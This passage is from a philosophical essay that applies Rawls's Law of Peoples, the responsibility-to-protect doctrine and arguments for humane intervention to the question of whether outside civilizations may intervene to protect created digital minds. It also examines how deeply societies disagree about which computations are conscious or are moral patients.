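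Rawls gives these rights three roles. A society must honour them to count as decent. They limit how much peoples may differ. Honouring them is also enough to make forceful intervention unjustified, and Rawls counts diplomatic and economic sanctions as forceful intervention, along with military force. A society that violates them is an outlaw state, as is one that goes to war for gain. Some societies honour the rights but give their members no real say in politics. Rawls calls these benevolent absolutisms and does not count them as well-ordered peoples, but they keep the right to defend themselves.

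Rawls has other reasons for tolerating decent peoples besides the danger of misjudging a foreign country. Contempt from liberal peoples would wound decent peoples' self-respect and cause lasting bitterness. A decent society can reform itself, and is more likely to do so if others respect it. He also thinks it is good for people to belong to a particular political culture and take part in its public life.

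### Whether Rawls tolerates too much

Many critics are cosmopolitans, who hold that justice is ultimately about individuals. Tan (2005), in *International Toleration*, argues that Rawls tolerates more from illiberal governments abroad than a liberal state tolerates from illiberal groups at home. A liberal state puts up with illiberal religions, but it does not let them replace its constitution. Tan worries most about dissenters. A woman in a decent society who objects to the authority of a male head of household over her might have to raise that objection through him. Rawls would let her emigrate, but she would lose her language, friends and family, and no other country would have to admit her. A created mind would be worse off, because it would also need somebody abroad to run it.

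Tan reports similar doubts from Thomas Pogge, who asks why the representatives of liberal peoples, who value free speech and the vote, would settle for a list that omits both. Beitz (2000), in *Rawls's Law of peoples*, traces the main theoretical disagreement to Rawls's tendency to treat whole societies as moral agents with interests of their own. According to Tan, Beitz also complains that Rawls assumes from the start that a good theory must include toleration of decent peoples, when we are supposed to use the theory to decide whom to tolerate.

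One reply to Pogge is that the representatives don't need a longer list, because liberal peoples already protect free speech and the vote at home. *Toleration, Decency and Self-Determination in The Law of Peoples* argues that writing such rights into international law would take away some of their control over their own affairs. For example, a liberal people facing repeated terrorism might restrict speech that supports the terrorists, and it should decide this through its own public debate. The paper also says that calling a decent government oppressive requires a standard for how governments should use power, and that critics who take this standard from liberalism assume what they have to prove. This is a fair reply to someone who says that decent peoples are oppressive by definition. It doesn't answer the woman who has to complain through the head of her household, since she could object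 to that without appealing to liberalism.

Shang (2021), in *The Two Faces of Decent Peoples*, quotes a historical argument by David Reidy, another defender of Rawls. If only societies with modern liberal rights could claim to be left alone, England and the United States would have had no such claim at the end of the nineteenth century, when women could not vote in national elections, and other states could have coerced them into changing. Few people would welcome that conclusion, but Tan's view does not commit him to it. He separates judging a society from intervening in it, and thinks that few wars to impose liberal rights would be proportionate. He would deny decent peoples full standing, criticize them openly and offer them incentives to reform, while Rawls thinks liberal governments should not offer such incentives. The two sides therefore disagree much more about how much respect decent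 peoples are owed than about whether to go to war with them.

Shang also finds an inconsistency that is harder for Rawls to explain. Rawls thinks decent peoples deserve respect largely because their governments listen to dissent, yet his list of rights leaves out free expression and peaceful assembly. A regime could silence its critics and still respect every right on the list. Rawls would not consider it decent, but his account would still rule out forceful intervention against it. Shang proposes treating such regimes as a separate type and revising the list, which seems right if dissent matters as much as Rawls says.

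Suppose the heirs allow only minds of the oldest design to hold high office, but hear everyone else's objections and answer them. Their society would resemble Kazanistan. Rawls would accept it as an equal and Tan would press it to change, but neither would support military intervention. Tan would be suspicious of the contented workers' silence. He says that a society without visible dissent may simply be a tyranny that has kept its members from developing opposing views. This fits indoctrinated minds better than minds designed to be content, but Tan's advice to investigate such a society applies to both.

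### The harmless society that sacrifices its slaves

Rawls comes closest to the problem of created minds in a footnote on the right to go to war. He asks whether outsiders may interfere with a weak, unthreatening state simply because it violates human rights. He thinks there is at least a provisional case for some kind of intervention. Outsiders have no way to influence primitive societies that have no contact with liberal or decent ones, he says, but they may be able to influence a more developed society that wants trade or other cooperation.

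Rawls then imagines a developed society resembling that of the Aztecs. It does no harm to any law-abiding people, but it holds its own lower class as slaves and keeps the younger ones available for human sacrifice in its temples. He thinks outsiders should first try tactfully to make the society realize that it cannot take part in a system of cooperation while it does this, and that taking part would benefit it. If the offences are egregious and the society does not respond to sanctions, he says, forceful intervention "would be acceptable and would be called for".

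Much like the rulers of this society, the prisoners' makers do terrible things to those inside without threatening anyone outside. If the prisoners have human rights, Rawls's reasoning permits force against the makers once milder measures have failed.

Most of the reasons Rawls gives for the footnote's position do not fully support it. In the main text, he says that liberal and decent peoples refuse to tolerate outlaw states because these states are aggressive and dangerous, and everyone is safer if they change. According to Tan, Samuel Freeman defends Rawls in a similar way, arguing that a state which abuses only its own citizens is still a potential threat to world peace. But Rawls stipulates that the Aztec-like society is harmless to other peoples. He also says that slavery and human sacrifice cannot be part of any system of cooperation, which is a good reason to exclude the society from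 such a system but a poor reason to invade it. The only remaining ground for force is the rights of the slaves. Rawls does hold that human rights bind every society, whether or not it recognizes them. However, he says little about why this should justify war when no other people is in danger, so he does not fully argue for the conclusion that outsiders need to justify intervening.

Rawls contrasts the Aztec-like society with isolated societies, but he says only that outsiders cannot influence the isolated ones. This gives their rulers no moral right to sacrifice anyone. He also seems to assume that isolated societies are primitive, but a value civilization might be extremely advanced and need nothing from its neighbours. Persuasion and sanctions work on the Aztec-like society because it wants to trade. Outsiders facing self-sufficient makers would therefore exhaust Rawls's peaceful steps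 much sooner than he supposed, and would then have to choose between using force and doing nothing.

### Who counts as a member

The makers could reply that the victims are not members of their people, as could the rulers of the Aztec-like society. Rawls's wording gives this reply some support, because he says a decent people's law must secure human rights for "all members of the people" but must impose duties on "all persons within the people's territory". Taken literally, this would let a society impose duties on someone without giving them rights.

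Rawls cannot close the gap by appealing to the nature of persons. He deliberately avoids basing human rights on claims that some decent peoples might reject, such as that human beings have equal worth in the eyes of God or have intellectual powers that entitle them to rights. Instead, he presents human rights as conditions that any system of social cooperation must meet. The makers can accept this and say that they cooperate with one another, while the prisoners are just something they keep.

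Replacing peoples with individuals in the international original position, as cosmopolitans propose, would not help either, because someone must first decide which minds get a representative. If the makers decide, they will leave the prisoners out. A representative would forbid the torment if she did not know whether she represented a maker or a prisoner, but that requires the prisoners to be represented in the first place.

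Buchanan says a government must protect the rights of every person under its power, and Rawls's own examples suggest that he would agree. Rawls treats the sacrificed slaves as victims of human rights violations without asking whether their society considers them members. He says that slavery in the American South violated the rights of nearly half the population. He calls ancient Athens an autocracy in which 35,000 male members of the assembly ruled about 300,000 people. He also holds that a people at war must respect the human rights of enemy soldiers and civilians, who are not its members. Rawls's phrase about members is probably careless drafting.

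If created minds with humanlike abilities are persons, this rule protects the prisoners fully. It also makes outlaws of the contented workers' makers, who own the workers and do not let them leave. The makers have the power to own, confine and erase the workers whether or not they use force, and Rawls's list forbids slavery without an exception for willing slaves. The makers therefore can't excuse themselves by saying that Rawls describes a slave economy as one that runs on commands imposed by force, and that their workers need no forcing. The erasures also look somewhat like human sacrifice. Still, Rawls reserves forceful intervention for egregious offences, and the workers' contentment makes it harder to call these offences egregious. If the makers gave up ownership, let the workers leave and stopped erasing them, but still gave them no political role, they would be running a benevolent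 absolutism. Outsiders could then criticize them but could not use force.

The heirs are persons as well as citizens, so the rule adds nothing to their protection. It does not protect the simulated animals in the disputed programs, even if they feel pain. It would also fail to protect the prisoners if they could suffer terribly but could not reason or plan. It seems wrong that their lower intelligence should make their torment the makers' private business.

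**Counting every sentient being** would protect those prisoners, and the simulated animals if they feel anything. It would also change the list of rights, because a creature that only feels has no use for liberty of conscience or equality before the law. The right not to be tortured could stay on the list, and perhaps a limited right to life.

Rawls's method gives this rule little support. Simulated mice do not cooperate with their makers, so the idea that human rights are conditions of cooperation does not cover them. Representatives of peoples would also have little reason to agree to the rule, because they protect their own people's interests and many peoples profit from animals. If severe cruelty to a sentient creature made a society an outlaw, almost all liberal democracies would be outlaws because of factory farming.

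That might only show that almost every liberal democracy does something terrible, and Rawls does not think outsiders may invade every outlaw state. But he wanted a limit that very different peoples could recognize and enforce together. If nearly all of them violated it, each would have a pretext for acting against the others, and few would have standing to object. The rule would also require civilizations to agree about which computations feel anything, and they may disagree in good faith.

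The proposal to leave membership to each people has some appeal, because deciding who belongs is a large part of governing oneself. Rawls thinks that peoples have at least a qualified right to limit immigration. If the heirs want to decide when a newly copied mind becomes a citizen, foreigners have no obvious reason to decide for them.

As a rule about who has human rights, though, it removes the limit altogether, because a government could commit any crime on Rawls's list as long as it first declared that the victims were not members. The makers could declare this of the prisoners and go on tormenting them. If the makers were peaceful abroad and treated one another well, they would then qualify as a decent people, and other civilizations would have to respect them as equals and could not even impose sanctions. The workers' makers could do the same, and so could the rulers of the Aztec-like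 society, by announcing that the lower class had never belonged to their people.

The proposal is more reasonable if it covers only political membership. A people could decide who votes, who holds office and whom to admit from abroad, while everyone under its power kept the basic rights. Countries already make this distinction, since they may deny foreign visitors the vote but may not enslave them. Created minds need the basic rights even more than visitors do, because a visitor usually has another government to protect her and these minds have never had one.

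## The responsibility to protect, and its extension beyond human beings

At a United Nations summit in 2005, the world's governments declared that every state must protect its populations from genocide, war crimes, ethnic cleansing and crimes against humanity, and that other states may act through the UN if a state plainly fails to do so. This principle, called the responsibility to protect, or R2P, came close to a rule that a state must respect the basic rights of everyone under its power. It grew out of the 1990s, when the UN failed to stop the genocide in Rwanda and the massacre at Srebrenica in Bosnia, and NATO bombed Yugoslavia over Kosovo without the UN's permission. Kofi Annan, then the UN Secretary-General, asked those who thought intervention an unacceptable assault on sovereignty how they would respond to another Rwanda.

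### The commission's report of 2001

Canada set up the twelve-member International Commission on Intervention and State Sovereignty, which argued in *The Responsibility to Protect* (2001) that sovereignty carries duties as well as rights. A state must protect its own people, and if it is unwilling or unable to do so, the responsibility passes to other states. They should try to prevent disasters, react if they happen, and help to rebuild afterwards.

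The commission allowed military force in only two situations. One is large-scale loss of life, whether the state causes it, neglects to prevent it or has collapsed. The other is large-scale ethnic cleansing by killing, expulsion, terror or rape. The commissioners did not set a number for "large scale", but they said outsiders with clear evidence of a coming massacre could act before it began. Famine after a state's collapse can qualify, and so can a natural disaster that a government will not or cannot deal with. Systematic racial discrimination, the imprisonment of political opponents and military coups do not qualify, though they may justify sanctions.

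Outsiders with a just cause must also meet four precautionary conditions:

- Their main purpose must be to halt or avert suffering. They may have other motives too, but they may not set out to change borders or, as an end in itself, to overthrow a government.
- They must have reasonable grounds for believing that milder measures would fail, though they need not have tried every one.
- They must use the least force that will protect people, and disturb the country's political system no more than that requires.
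- They must have a reasonable chance of success and must not expect to make things worse.

The commissioners admitted that the last condition would probably rule out military action against any of the Security Council's five permanent members, or any other major power. They replied to the charge of double standards that being unable to intervene everywhere is no reason never to intervene. That seems right, but it means that a powerful civilization could torment its created minds with much less risk of intervention than a weak one.

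The commission said that every proposed intervention should go to the Security Council first. It asked the permanent members not to veto a rescue that had majority support unless their own vital interests were at stake. If the Council refused or delayed, the General Assembly could support the intervention by a two-thirds majority, or a regional organization could act within its own area and seek the Council's approval afterwards. The commissioners did not endorse coalitions that act on their own authority. But they warned that such coalitions would form if the Council failed to act during a slaughter, and they left open whether bypassing the Council would damage international order more than the slaughter would.

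These thresholds give odd results for created minds. The makers of the tormented prisoners kill and expel nobody, so the commission's rules would allow outsiders to impose sanctions but not to attack, even though the prisoners beg for help. The makers of the contented workers erase them whenever a better version is ready. If erasing a mind is killing it, this is large-scale loss of life, and the commission's threshold might permit force on the workers' behalf even though they are satisfied. The problem rarely arises among human beings, because rulers who torture people on a vast scale usually kill many of them as well.

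### What governments accepted in 2005

The summit's two main paragraphs, which the United Nations' *About the Responsibility to Protect* prints in full, are more cautious than the report. Paragraph 138 makes each state responsible for protecting its populations from genocide, war crimes, ethnic cleansing and crimes against humanity. Paragraph 139 gives the international community a responsibility to help by diplomatic, humanitarian and other peaceful means. If these are inadequate and the national authorities "manifestly fail" to protect their populations, governments say they are "prepared to take collective action" through the Security Council, case by case.

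The commission had looked mainly at how many people were dying or fleeing, but governments at the summit required that someone be committing one of the four crimes, so a famine or an earthquake no longer qualifies by itself. They also replaced "unwilling or unable" with "manifestly fail", which sounds harder to prove. They left out the four precautionary conditions, the appeal to the permanent members to hold back their vetoes, and the alternatives to the Security Council. They also weakened the responsibility to react, which for the commission could include force in extreme cases. Governments accepted a responsibility only to use peaceful means and said they were prepared to go further. The two paragraphs are a political commitment based on existing law and give no state a new right to use force.

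Although everyone at the summit was thinking only of human beings, two of the changes would help created minds. The commission wrote mostly of a state's people or citizens, while the summit wrote of "populations", which makes it harder for the prisoners' makers to argue that the prisoners are not members. The summit's list of crimes also fits created minds better because it includes crimes against humanity. Under the statute of the International Criminal Court, these include torture and enslavement when they are part of a widespread or systematic attack on civilians, and the attack need not be military. If created minds can be a population, the list covers the prisoners and perhaps the workers, whose makers own them.

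### Libya in 2011

In February 2011 many Libyans rose against Muammar Qaddafi. By mid-March his army was approaching Benghazi, the rebels' main city, and he had promised to show no mercy to those who resisted. On 17 March the Security Council passed Resolution 1973 by ten votes to none, with Brazil, China, Germany, India and Russia abstaining. The resolution demanded a ceasefire, banned flights over Libya, and authorized states to take "all necessary measures" to protect civilians and civilian areas under threat of attack. It excluded a foreign occupation force. The Council had never before authorized force to protect civilians against the wishes of a functioning government.

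American, British and French forces began bombing two days later, and Qaddafi's army failed to take Benghazi. NATO soon took over the campaign, which lasted seven months. Aircraft hit command centres in Tripoli as well as troops near threatened towns, and some of the intervening states armed or advised the rebels. In April the African Union proposed a ceasefire, but the rebels rejected it because it left Qaddafi in place. Tripoli fell in August. In October NATO aircraft struck Qaddafi's convoy as he fled the town of Sirte, and rebels caught and killed him.

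Russia and China, along with South Africa, which had voted for the resolution, complained that NATO had turned a mandate to protect civilians into a war to change the government. The American, British and French leaders wrote in April that their mandate was not to remove Qaddafi by force, but that they could not imagine a future for Libya with him in power. Their defenders argued that no rebel town would be safe while he had an army. Each side could have quoted the commission, which held that overthrowing a regime is not in itself a legitimate aim but that disabling its capacity to harm its people may be essential. The defence of Benghazi fits the second description well. It is harder to explain why the intervening states did so little to press the rebels to accept the ceasefire that the resolution had demanded.

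As the resolution required, no foreign force occupied Libya, but the country also got little help with rebuilding. Militias kept their weapons, and fighters and arms spread into Mali. By 2014 Libya had two rival governments and another civil war. In 2016 a committee of the British House of Commons concluded that ministers had overestimated the threat to civilians and had let a limited intervention drift into regime change. Defenders of the war could point to Syria, where nobody intervened in a similar way and far more people died. But the Libyan war had some influence on the response to Syria as well, because Russia cited it when it and China vetoed a resolution on Syria in October 2011.

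A mandate to protect created minds would raise the dispute over regime change much sooner than a mandate to protect human beings. To stop the makers from running the same prisoners again, rescuers would have to take control of the computers, which in a digital society is close to governing.

### Rebels who expect a rescue

In a 2008 paper on the Balkans, the American political scientist Alan Kuperman argues that the promise of rescue helps cause massacres. He calls this moral hazard, an insurance term for the way cover against a loss encourages people to take risks.

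1. Mass killing is often a government's retaliation against an armed revolt by a group that is too weak to win or to defend its own civilians.
2. Such a group would usually not rebel if it expected to fight alone.
3. The prospect of foreign help makes revolt look more promising, so some groups rebel that would otherwise have stayed quiet.
4. The government then attacks the group's civilians, and the rescuers come too late or not at all.

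A policy of rescue would therefore cause some massacres even if it stopped others. Kuperman relied partly on interviews with Bosnian Muslim and Kosovo Albanian leaders, some of whom said they had counted on outside intervention. The commission had warned in 2001 that the internal order of every state suffers when rebels believe violence will win them foreign support.

In 2013, Kuperman applied the argument to Libya. He estimated that when NATO intervened, about 1,000 people had died and the war was nearly over. By his estimate, the intervention made the war about six times as long and its death toll at least seven times as high. He also noted that Qaddafi had offered to spare rebels who laid down their arms. His estimates depend on what Qaddafi's army would have done in Benghazi, which nobody can know. The revolt also began before anyone had offered to rescue the rebels, so the estimates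 are better evidence that intervention can prolong a war than that it can start one.

Alex Bellamy and Paul Williams replied in 2012 that revolts and atrocities had not become more common as the doctrine spread. Rescue is also so unreliable that a sensible rebel leader would hardly stake his people's lives on it. The trend is weak evidence either way, because many other things affect the number of wars and could easily hide a small effect. A better reply is that some victims, such as the Jews of Europe under Hitler, had not rebelled, so the first premise leaves out some of the worst cases. Kuperman doesn't reject every rescue. He would refuse to help rebels unless the government's retaliation was grossly disproportionate, and would have outsiders reward peaceful movements instead. The Kosovo Albanians resisted peacefully for most of the 1990s and gained little from it.

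Moral hazard is a small worry in the case of the tormented prisoners, who cannot start a revolt, but it could be a large one where created minds have some freedom and a harsh government. A rebel leader who had stored a copy of himself abroad could provoke a massacre and survive it, while his followers without copies would die.

### Where the doctrine stands in 2025 and 2026

The General Assembly still debates R2P every year. The Global Centre for the Responsibility to Protect's *UN General Assembly Debate on the Responsibility to Protect, 2025* (2025) records that 58 states and the European Union spoke on behalf of 99 countries in the doctrine's twentieth year. Inter Press Service's *Does the UN Overstep Its Responsibility to Protect Mandate?* (2025) reports that many powerful members spoke against the doctrine, some accusing the UN of exceeding its mandate. Indonesia supported the doctrine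 but called Gaza its "most urgent test", according to Global Issues' *A Growing Gap between Principle and Implementation* (2025).

In July 2026, 50 states and two regional organizations spoke on behalf of 89 countries at the UN General Assembly's plenary meeting on the responsibility to protect. The Global Centre's *Summary of the 2026 UN General Assembly Plenary Meeting* (2026) says that the overwhelming majority of speakers reaffirmed paragraphs 138 and 139. The Global Centre campaigns for the doctrine, but its summary also reports much criticism. Twenty speakers, representing 68 states, raised Gaza and the Palestinian territories in connection with double standards. Most of those who discussed the Security Council complained that vetoes, or the threat of them, had paralysed it.

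The UN's account, *Responsibility to Protect Begins at Home, Speakers Tell General Assembly*, reports that 118 states support a French and Mexican proposal for the Security Council's permanent members not to use their vetoes in cases of mass atrocity. This revives an idea the commission put forward in 2001. Myanmar's delegate said more than 8,000 people had died since the 2021 coup and asked for binding action by the Council. Rwanda's delegate said the UN gets plenty of early warnings but does not act on them early. Cuba rejected the doctrine, objecting that there are no clear criteria for who decides when it applies and that powerful states use humanitarian aims as a pretext for overthrowing governments.

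States therefore agree much more on the wording than on when to use force. The 2026 debate was mostly about prevention, early warning and courts. Cuba's question would be harder for value civilizations than it is for the UN, because they might have no common council.

### The case for humane intervention

All these documents concern human beings. Cochrane and Cooke (2016), in *‘Humane Intervention’*, ask whether outsiders may also use military force to protect the basic rights of sentient animals, meaning animals that can experience the world and have interests in what happens to them. They borrow their framework from the political theorist Simon Caney, who defends humanitarian intervention on four premises:

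1. Intervention can sometimes succeed by acceptable means.
2. All individuals have morally important interests and rights.
3. These rights give outsiders duties to protect people as well as duties not to harm them.
4. A state has no right to rule unless it respects these rights.

Caney takes the premises to show that intervention can be justified in principle, though any actual intervention must pass further tests. He wrote the premises with human beings in mind, but Cochrane and Cooke argue that each one also holds for animals.

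They cite the Sea Shepherd Conservation Society as evidence that intervention can work. This campaign group has stopped some whaling by sabotaging ships in harbour, boarding them and blocking them at sea. Its record shows that force can protect animals, though closing a country's farms against its government's will would be much harder. But Caney's premise requires only that intervention could succeed, so the example may be enough.

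Cochrane and Cooke argue that animals have rights using the interest theory, on which someone has a right if one of their interests is strong enough to give others a duty. Most states already forbid cruelty to animals, apparently for the animals' own sake, which suggests that the interest in not suffering is strong enough. Cochrane and Cooke also defend a right to continued life, because many animals can look forward to pleasant experiences, such as the next meal, and having more of these would make their lives better. However, Cochrane and Cooke think that most humans have a stronger right to life than most animals, because humans have closer psychological ties to their future selves and plans that death would cut short. A stronger claim can override either the right not to suffer or the right to life.

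The duty to protect arises because securing a right takes more than forbidding its violation. A government cannot stop torture just by ordering its police not to torture people. It also has to pay for training and supervision. For animals, the duty falls first on their own state and its citizens. If that state and its citizens are responsible for serious violations, or are unable or unwilling to prevent them, the duty passes to outsiders.

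The premise about the right to rule is easy to extend to animals if institutions matter only because they protect individuals, but harder if a state's authority comes from consent, which animals cannot give. Cochrane and Cooke answer that no state has the explicit consent of all its human citizens either. Consent theorists therefore usually ask what ideal citizens would agree to in ideal circumstances, and the standard answer is a state that protects their rights. Animals could not take part even in this hypothetical agreement, but an agreement can also protect those who do not make it. Rawls thought that justice covers infants and people with severe mental disabilities, who cannot take part because of "fortuitous circumstances". Some animal rights theorists say that being born an animal is equally a matter of luck. On that view, a state that violates its animals' basic rights has broken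 the hypothetical contract.

This is the weakest step. We can easily imagine a disabled man without his disability, but a mouse able to negotiate a constitution would hardly be the same creature. A better argument available to Cochrane and Cooke is that animals feel the effects of state power whether or not they could have had a say in it. That supports protecting them directly and makes the imaginary contract less important.

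### Why no state may act at present

Caney's tests for a particular intervention are close to the commission's conditions. Cochrane and Cooke write that a just cause is "incredibly easy" to find, because every state violates animals' basic rights on a vast scale. The United States alone kills more than nine billion land animals a year for food. Cochrane and Cooke also think some interventions would have a reasonable chance of success. On last resort, they follow Caney in requiring outsiders to consider less awful measures seriously, without wasting time on those they know will fail.

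Proportionality is harder to satisfy, because war puts human lives at risk and most human beings have a stronger right to life than most animals. Cochrane and Cooke describe two kinds of case in which intervention might still be proportionate. One involves animals whose mental abilities may make them persons, such as the dolphins that hunters kill each year at Taiji in Japan. The other is an attack on a large centre of mechanized slaughter, if it would endanger only a few people. They concede that the risk to people would be hard to limit where this kind of farming is part of ordinary life.

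No intervention to protect animals passes the test of legitimate authority. The Security Council can authorize force to protect human beings, and some people read Resolution 1973 as an example, but no international body has the job of protecting animals' rights. Existing treaties deal with endangered species or with human health. Individual states cannot take on the job, and neither can a coalition of democracies of the kind Buchanan and the political scientist Robert Keohane proposed for preventive force, because they all commit the same wrong themselves. Cochrane and Cooke conclude that humane intervention is justifiable in principle but not at present. They also conclude that every existing state lacks legitimacy and must transform its treatment of animals, and that states should build institutions to protect animals.

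Caney himself doubts that anyone now has legitimate authority for humanitarian intervention either, because the Security Council is so unrepresentative. Anyone who thinks a state could rightly have stopped the Rwandan genocide without the Council's permission therefore has reason to question whether authority is an absolute condition. If it isn't, the case against humane intervention rests mainly on the states' own guilt.

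### The same steps for created minds

In some respects, created minds fit the framework better than animals do. Minds with humanlike abilities can have plans and close ties to their future selves, so by Cochrane and Cooke's reasoning, they have as strong a right to life as human beings. Outsiders who risked human lives to save them would face the same proportionality test as in a rescue of human beings. One danger is that very large numbers of victims could make almost any war look proportionate.

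If, as this account holds, a mind has a stronger right to life when it looks further ahead, makers could weaken that right by building minds that never think beyond the current shift. Erasing such a mind would then be only a minor wrong. Cochrane and Cooke might object to depriving a mind of any future to care about, but that mind could not have existed with a different nature, so the non-identity problem makes it hard to say who suffered the loss. Makers can't weaken the right not to suffer in the same way, because they can remove a mind's interest in avoiding suffering only by building a mind that doesn't suffer, and the outsiders would have no complaint about that.

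Hypothetical consent is a useful test only if the people making the imaginary agreement do not share the contented workers' designed wish to serve. Even after reasoning perfectly about all the facts, the workers would presumably agree to whatever suits their makers, because that wish would survive the reasoning. People without the wish would forbid the erasures, but they might allow the rest of the workers' situation, since the basic rights that Cochrane and Cooke defend cover only suffering and death. Simulated mice cannot reason because their makers chose to make them that way. If lacking reason through bad luck is a poor ground for denying someone protection, lacking it through the choice of a party that gains from the denial is a worse one.

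Outsiders have a just cause to intervene for the prisoners but not for the heirs, assuming that the laws the outsiders dislike leave everyone's basic rights intact. They have one in the case of the disputed programs only if the simulated animals can feel. The chance of success depends mainly on how well the makers can defend themselves. The requirement that intervention be a last resort would be less strict than it is on Earth, because minds that run thousands of times faster than their rescuers cannot wait for a long negotiation.

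Getting authority to intervene is a more lasting obstacle. Any council that civilizations set up would probably include many that create minds themselves. The commission found that regional organizations seldom want to intervene in their members' affairs, partly because a government that supports one intervention may be the target of the next. Civilizations that all profited from created minds would have the same reason to refuse authorization.

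Whether any of them would have clean enough hands to intervene depends on how strict the standard is. Cochrane and Cooke accept that no state has a spotless record on human rights, and ask only that a state not violate basic rights on a massive scale. All present states fail this test for animals, but value civilizations might differ from one another far more than present states do. Some might create no minds at all, or create a few and treat them well. However, a civilization able to send an army to its neighbour would need an enormous economy, and mistreating minds may be the cheapest way to run one. The civilizations most able to carry out a rescue might therefore be among the most likely to fail the test.

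A state that commits violations may sometimes still be justified in stopping another state's, just as a man who beats his own children may still pull a stranger's child out of a river. Cochrane and Cooke accept that stopping some violations is better than stopping none, but reply that states should usually begin at home, where they understand the causes better and don't have to fight a war or disturb international order. That is a good argument against a civilization neglecting its own prisoners to free its neighbour's, but it does not show that a civilization able to free both should leave the neighbour's prisoners where they are.

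A rescuer's record matters more as evidence of what it will do next. Because a rescue could be so profitable, bystanders need some reason to believe that the rescued minds will not be put to work for someone else. The best evidence is probably how the rescuer treats the minds it has created itself. A civilization that wanted others to accept its rescues could first open its computers to the digital inspector that Bostrom and Shulman describe. Several civilizations could agree that only those that had passed this inspection might vote for a rescue or take part in one. This would partly answer Cuba's question about who decides. But somebody would have to tell the inspector which computations can suffer, and the civilizations might disagree about that.

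## Intervening when civilizations disagree about which computations are moral patients

Inspection can settle disagreements between two civilizations about facts, but not about consciousness or value. The makers of the disputed programs could let an inspector examine their computers, publish everything the inspector found and still not convince the outsiders that the simulated animals feel nothing.

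A factual disagreement is about what a program does. The outsiders might believe that a simulated mouse remembers where it injured its paw and avoids that place, while the makers say the program only looks up how often injured mice die. An inspector could settle this by reading the code.

A disagreement about consciousness concerns whether doing these things involves feeling anything. Suppose the outsiders accept global workspace theory, on which a state is conscious if its content is available to many specialized processes at once. The inspector could confirm that the mouse's pain signal is available in this way. But the makers might accept integrated information theory, on which consciousness depends on the machine's physical structure and not on the program it runs. Supporters of this theory generally think that an ordinary digital computer has almost no consciousness, even if it simulates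 a brain perfectly. The makers could therefore accept the inspector's whole report and still see no reason to change what they do. Bostrom and Shulman reject integrated information theory because it allows a system to have any amount of consciousness regardless of its psychological functions, but the makers could answer with a philosophical argument of their own. The number of victims also depends partly on theory. An inspector can count how many times a program runs, but can't confirm Bostrom and Shulman's view that running it twice produces twice as much experience.

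A disagreement about value concerns what makes something a moral patient. The two sides might agree that a program feels nothing and still disagree about whether its goals matter. Experts surveyed by Caviola and Saad gave a median probability of only 10 per cent that a computer could have welfare without subjective experience, but few of them engaged with the published arguments for it. According to *The Sentience Readiness Index* (2026), John Danaher would give a robot moral status comparable to that of a being whose performance it matched. Pope Leo drew a line between humanity and machines in an encyclical of May 2026, as The News' *Could AIs become conscious?* (2026) reports. Someone who holds such a view on religious grounds need not give it up when a new theory of consciousness appears.

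Consciousness and value can be hard to separate. Tomasik (2011), in *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering*, worries about subroutines so similar to the pain programs in human brains "that we consider them to actually suffer". If there is no sharp line between programs that suffer and programs that don't, saying that a borderline program suffers may be partly a decision to care about it.

### How deep the disagreement runs

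Schwitzgebel doubts that anyone will settle the question of consciousness soon. In a 2025 overview, he argues that people will shortly build systems that are conscious according to some mainstream theories but not others, and will not know which theories are right.

Shiller, Duffy and colleagues (2026), in *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model*, show how much estimates of whether a system is conscious depend on the theory of consciousness used. They collected judgements, mostly from experts, about which of 206 possible signs of consciousness several systems had, such as a model of themselves or a carbon-based body. They then calculated how probable these judgements made consciousness under each of thirteen views of what it is. With a starting probability of one in six, the median results ranged across these views from 2 to 57 per cent for the language models of 2024 and from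 20 to 82 per cent for chickens. Only two experts filled in the survey on chickens, and Shiller and colleagues warn against reading any of these figures as real probabilities.

One reason for the warning is that the results depend heavily on the starting probability, which was largely arbitrary. On average, the evidence about the language models was about 0.43 times as likely if they were conscious as if they were not. Roughly, someone who began with a 90 per cent probability that the models were conscious should move to about 79 per cent, and someone who began at 1 per cent should move to about 0.4 per cent. Both would have responded correctly to the same evidence and would still disagree widely.

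The theories might disagree even more about the simulated animals in the disputed programs. In the model, chickens scored highest on views that stress biology or control of a body, while language models scored highest on views that stress intelligence and humanlike behaviour. A detailed enough simulation of a chicken would have the chicken's organization but not its living tissue, and would be no more intelligent than a chicken.

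Forecasts also vary with the kind of expert. Caviola and Saad's participants gave a median probability of 20 per cent that someone will have created a digital mind by 2030 and 50 per cent by 2050. For 2040, the median was about 50 per cent among specialists in digital minds and among AI researchers, 35 per cent among philosophers and scientists, and 15 per cent among professional forecasters, of whom there were only seven.

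In May 2024, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues put similar questions to 582 AI researchers and 825 American adults (*Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, 2025). The median researcher gave a 1 per cent chance that AI systems already had subjective experience, 25 per cent that they would by 2034 and 70 per cent by 2100. The public's medians were 5, 30 and 60 per cent. Answers varied widely within each group, and both groups were also split over whether to protect the welfare of such systems for its own sake. *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (2026) reported that practitioners and the public differed on philosophical questions about consciousness.

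Caviola and Saad describe two other surveys from 2025. Ladak and Caviola asked whether AI systems could ever have real feelings, and about 25 per cent of people said yes, 44 per cent no and 31 per cent were unsure. When Anthis and colleagues asked whether AI sentience was possible, 38 per cent said yes, 24 per cent no and 38 per cent were unsure. The different wording may explain some of the gap. Ladak and Caviola also asked people to imagine that all relevant experts agreed that certain very humanlike systems had subjective experience, and most people still doubted that the systems would have much of it.

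All these people belong to one species and share most of their science. Civilizations with separate histories could disagree much more, although far more advanced science might settle questions that nobody on Earth can.

### Whether the disagreement is reasonable

Rawls (2005), in *Political Liberalism*, asks why people who reason carefully and in good faith go on disagreeing. He calls the causes the burdens of judgment:

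- The evidence is complex and conflicting.
- People who agree on what is relevant may weigh it differently.
- Concepts are vague and give no clear answer in hard cases.
- People's whole experience of life affects how they weigh evidence and values.
- There are often different kinds of moral consideration on both sides.
- No society has room for every value, so each has to choose among them.

Prejudice, stupidity and self-interest also cause disagreement, but Rawls leaves them off the list because they don't make a disagreement reasonable.

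The dispute over the simulated animals fits the list well. The evidence consists of many signs that count for more under some theories than others, and "pain" is a vague word for what happens in a simplified nervous system. Experience matters too, since the claim that silicon cannot feel would seem absurd to citizens who had uploaded themselves into computers centuries ago but might seem obvious to biological citizens who had only used computers as tools.

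Self-interest is harder to rule out, because the makers profit from the simulations. Outsiders could check whether the makers still follow their theory when it goes against their interests. If the makers deny that any program can feel, but give legal rights to digital copies of their own dead, they probably don't believe their theory. Here we assume the makers are sincere, so the dispute is reasonable in Rawls's sense.

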